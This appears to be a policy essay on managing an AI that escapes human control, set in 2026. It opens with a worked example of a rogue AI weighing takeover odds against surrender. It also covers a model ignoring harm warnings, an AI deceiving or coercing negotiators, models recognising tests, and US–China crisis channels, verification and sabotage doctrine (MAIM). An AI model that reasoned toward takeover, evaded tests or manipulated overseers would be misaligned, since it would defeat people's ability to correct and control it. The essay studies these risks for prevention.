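Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and being deleted at 0, and expects to be deleted if it tries and fails. If surrender also means deletion, even a 1 percent chance of success is worth taking. If people offer to store it safely instead, and it values that at 20, it should surrender unless its chance of success is above 20 percent. Officials could therefore influence its choice by making a takeover less likely to succeed or surrender more attractive.

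*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* relies on deterrence. If a country has enough food, medicine and backup power to survive its own emergency measures, its leaders are more likely to use them, which makes the threat to use them more believable. An AI planning a takeover would then be less sure of success. According to the paper, deterrence might fail if an AI expects its developer to replace it soon, because it would have little to lose and may take large risks.

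The example assumes that the AI weighs outcomes in this way and that people know what it values. Warnings about harm hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and a threat of deletion might have had just as little effect. A rogue AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise once they had regained control, and people could not easily check that the AI had kept its side of the deal. If it had many copies, an agreement with one might not bind the others.

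A capable AI could also use talks to mislead people. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might persuade, deceive or coerce those who would otherwise order a shutdown. Negotiation still seems worth studying in advance, since it would do much less damage than a nuclear explosion. In a crisis, officials should probably continue containing the AI while they talk, and separate the negotiators from the people who can restore its access.

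### What this implies for prevention

Vermeer told Vox that "we have only bad options left to us" if a malevolent AI has spread around the world. He thinks an extinction-scale AI catastrophe is improbable, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. His paper concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, so preventing a crisis is essential, and that governments should coordinate before one happens. Gruetzemacher largely agrees, but he peer-reviewed the paper, so his agreement isn't entirely independent.

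The conclusion strengthens the case for acting early. Suspending a model might prevent half of the expected loss if it is still inside one company, but almost none once it has spread. Vermeer mentions halting AI development, alignment research and using other AI systems as guardrails, but doesn't compare them to show which kind of prevention is best. Someone who thinks a global escape is extremely unlikely could accept everything he says about the three options for countering an AI that has spread and still oppose a halt.

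Governments can also make an escape less damaging. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of physics and computation, so engineers can design defences around those limits. Gruetzemacher's examples are robots that could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations that could have physical off switches nobody can override through a network.

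The physical switch is probably the safer of the two. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 showed that engineers designing a defence against a superintelligence can't be sure which of their mathematical assumptions it can break.

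## What can a state do about dangerous AI in another country?

A government that suspects that another country has lost control of an AI can warn it, restrict its supply of chips, negotiate limits, sabotage the programme or attack it. The milder options are unlikely to stop a dangerous system quickly, and sabotage or an attack could start a war.

### Why a foreign programme is harder to judge

If the warning concerns an American company, American officials can ask for its logs and send in testers. With a Chinese company, they would mostly have to rely on satellite images, intercepted messages and informants, which reveal far more about a programme's computing power than about how its models tend to behave. Foreign testers can closely examine the many models whose weights Chinese companies publish, but a warning would more likely concern an unreleased model.

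The other government would probably deny a loss of control whether or not one had happened, so officials could learn very little from a denial. That government might not know the truth itself, since a company could hide an accident from it. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, two days after the explosion. A rogue AI that attacked foreign computers would also leave traces abroad, but these could be harder to interpret than fallout, which clearly came from a damaged reactor, because a hacker can make an attack look as if it came from somewhere else.

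A warning can also look like a ploy. The United States has spent years trying to slow China's AI industry, so if it urged China to suspend its best model, Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether American companies would suspend theirs. The United States could make the warning more believable by accepting the same restriction, or by describing a test that Chinese engineers could run themselves. But accepting the restriction could mean giving up a lead for nothing if the warning were false, and describing the test might reveal how American spies had learned of the problem.

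### Warnings and the new US–China channel

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, neither of which defines an incident. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government still calls it AI in its English statement.

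The US and China have been slow to set up the channel. In November, more than six weeks after the agreement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of creating it at their next round of talks, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the two countries to share methods of testing models. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

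Economic officials seem to have led much of this work. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The trade consultations give them regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt talks about safety. In an emergency, the officials who answer the phone would need to reach the armed forces and the AI companies quickly, which a finance ministry may not be able to do.

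After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the agreement Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an incident earlier in 2026 shows that involving humans can guarantee little.

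### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look reliable. The military sent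 up aircraft, and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations to board, and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not comment. Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not comment either when AFP asked, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The outline of the story is fairly well supported, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

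One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, arguing that the episode could have led to human extinction and that people absorbed by imaginary rogue AI have neglected it. He is right that it deserved more attention. But for extinction to follow, a boarding would have had to lead to a fight, then a war, then a nuclear war, and an earlier case suggests that the first step is far from certain. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, China accepted an inspection in a Saudi port, and no such ingredients were found. The affair caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting.

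People could have stopped using the chatbot at any time in the 2026 incident, so it was not a loss of control. But it shows that the evidence in a crisis may come from an AI. If officials received a report that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, they should ask which parts a person had checked against the original intelligence.

It also shows the limits of a hotline. American officials found the error by rechecking their own evidence. If they had called Beijing first, Chinese officials would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. A call to propose an inspection, as in 1993, could still have helped by giving the Americans time to find the mistake. But the new channel might not have been used for that call, because it is for AI incidents and nobody knew this was one until the crisis was nearly over.

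A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI. Such a channel would be more likely to work if officials tested it every week than if they first used it in an emergency.

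The most valuable message might be a quick admission that a model has escaped. If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese hospitals, Washington would want to tell Beijing at once that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so the Americans should also offer the logs and any means of blocking the model. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries only five months after Chernobyl, but there is no equivalent treaty for AI.

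### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. With fewer good chips, a country can train and run fewer powerful models, which could give everyone more time to work out how to control them. But export controls take years to have this effect, and they would do almost nothing about a dangerous model already running on chips its developer owns.

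Curbs on AI chips also make cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the strains on US–China relations after the Shenzhen summit. If Chinese companies replace American chips with Chinese ones, American officials lose the sales records that now help them estimate how much computing power China has.

Export controls on chips might do more for safety as a bargaining tool. The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for the right to check how Chinese developers use them. It would have to value the inspections more than its lead in AI, and Chinese officials might doubt that it did.

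### Negotiated limits and what inspectors could verify

Two governments might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to let AI run AI research without people. Each would want to know that the other was keeping to the agreement.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, examines ten ways of detecting secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Some, such as satellite images and estimates of electricity use, need no permission from the other country. Others, such as visits to data centres and chip factories, need its consent. The most informative methods would need changes to the chips.

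| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images and electricity use | Many small sites working together |
| How many advanced chips are there? | Factory visits, sales and customs records | Smuggled chips |
| Did anyone train a model above the limit? | Records stored by the chips | Training on undeclared chips |
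| Can people control the model? | Tests of the model | A model that recognises tests, or one they never see |

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a developer trained an AI model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some of the chips and check that the recorded training would have produced them.

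Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 2 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 150 declared chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.98^150). But sampling works only for declared chips, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

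Governments would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to be 27 times lower after three years to keep that ability out of reach. Eventually the limit would cover too many ordinary computers to enforce.

The last row of the table matters most for a warning about loss of control, and inspectors can do the least there. They could confirm that a model was within a treaty's size limit and still not know whether it would resist correction. Governments could therefore verify limits on how developers build AI much more easily than a promise that the AI is safe.

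### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

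The promise of alerts may be the most useful part, since foreign governments could learn of an American accident even though the US government has not promised to tell them. But it might fail in a real emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably tell the US government first, as they did with the cryptographic flaws, and officials might ask them to keep a serious loss of control secret.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026)). A neutral body could reduce suspicion, because China might admit UN inspectors even though it would never admit American ones. But four days earlier Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, although Xi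 urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor would have to pursue the idea. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone seems more likely, and it would cover most of the leading developers.

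### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

If a rival refused to negotiate, a state could try to sabotage its programme. The best-known case for threatening this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four steps:

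1. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate every other state. If it lost control, it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.
3. They have the means. They could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it.
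4. Every state knows this. It expects rivals to wreck any attempt at dominance, so it doesn't make one.

The threat is against the AI project, not against cities as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres built far from where people live. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary because milder sabotage is relatively easy. They also think the great powers are already close to deterring each other in this way, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

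The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time. The three writers worry most about "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. They recommend that states tell one another how they would respond and make their projects more transparent, perhaps with AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state expects sabotage to be likely and harmful enough. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, staying level with its rivals at 0 and being sabotaged at −30. It will race unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 77 percent. To sabotage the project, rivals would have to notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each step had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51 percent, and the state would race.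 If the state valued being sabotaged at −200, perhaps because rivals would bomb its data centres, any chance above a third would deter it. Rivals may therefore need to threaten more damaging sabotage, which comes closer to war.

The argument also depends on a state choosing to take the risk. A threat can deter a government from racing to build AI, but it can't deter an accident the government doesn't foresee.

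### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI is taking over AI research gradually, so two governments might think the line had been crossed in different years. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfectly clear red lines and that governments can clarify them by talking. They have a point, but vague lines are more dangerous when a state has to attack first to enforce them. A government that is unsure can wait under nuclear deterrence, because it could still retaliate later, whereas waiting under MAIM might let the rival win.

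A state might also fail to detect the project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. A data centre running AI researchers would look much like one serving customers, and a developer could spread its work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies can recruit staff and intercept their messages, so they don't have to rely on satellites. That is probably true of a project with thousands of employees, but it is less reassuring about a small secret team. Even good spies might find the project without finding every backup of the model.

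The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. The victim might answer an attack on a data centre by attacking banks or power stations, and neither side could be sure where the other would stop. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but it won't deter a victim that mistakes it for a technical fault. Tampering with a model's training could also make the model harder to control, which is what a state worried about rogue AI is trying to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states have reasons to sabotage each other anyway, so it is safer to settle the steps in advance than to improvise.

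The argument that states have an incentive to attack dangerous AI projects in other countries is persuasive, but that incentive is not enough to create a stable peace. The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It shows that a state can damage a secret programme without starting a war. But it only delayed Iran, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

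### Preventive attack

A state that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to stop an AI from escaping human control would risk starting a nuclear war. Suppose officials think there is a 14 percent chance that the AI is about to escape and cause a global disaster, and that an attack would be 50 percent likely to stop it. The attack would then have a 7 percent chance of preventing the disaster. If a nuclear war would be about as bad, the attack makes sense only if it has less than a 7 percent chance of starting one, even before officials count the people it kills directly. If officials instead thought the chance of escape was 57 percent, the limit would rise to about 28 percent, which shows how a frightened government could persuade itself to attack a nuclear power.

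The 50 percent figure is probably too high, since bombs wouldn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere. An attack could also make the next programme more dangerous. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer working in hiding would probably do less safety testing and would certainly have fewer outsiders checking its work.

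An attack might be defensible if the other government had lost control of the AI, admitted it and asked for help, perhaps because it couldn't reach its own data centre. That would be joint emergency action, and the two governments would need a working communication channel to arrange it.

### Riding out the race

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that don't depend on threatening anyone's AI programme. One is Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026. They want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They would also have it keep as many long-term options open as possible, make its AI industry more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which might otherwise tempt the rival into aggression.

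A country that can survive a nuclear first strike doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first alarm. The same reasoning seems to apply to AGI. If the United States could survive a rival reaching AGI first, it would have less reason to attack on doubtful intelligence, and it could spend a week checking a report like the one about the Chinese ship.

However, Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects remain easy to sabotage. Rideout would make American projects harder to sabotage. Chinese officials could see this as preparation for a race that nobody could stop, and might attack before the defences were ready.

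Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an earlier collection of papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security, considers what could make a race to AGI unstable. Its summary predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer. This is a wider subject than MAIM addresses, since a race can lead to war through fear and misjudgement even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

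Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Assurance could reduce the conflict between Rideout and MAIM. If the United States protected its laboratories while letting China check that they weren't automating all their research, China would have less to fear from the protection. But each side would have to believe the other's assurances, which again depends on what inspectors can verify.

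Building resilience is the response a government can begin without a rival's consent or good intelligence about the rival's AI programme. Measures worth taking anyway, such as keeping clean backups, would not prevent a foreign accident or a deliberate act disguised as one, but they would limit the harm from either.
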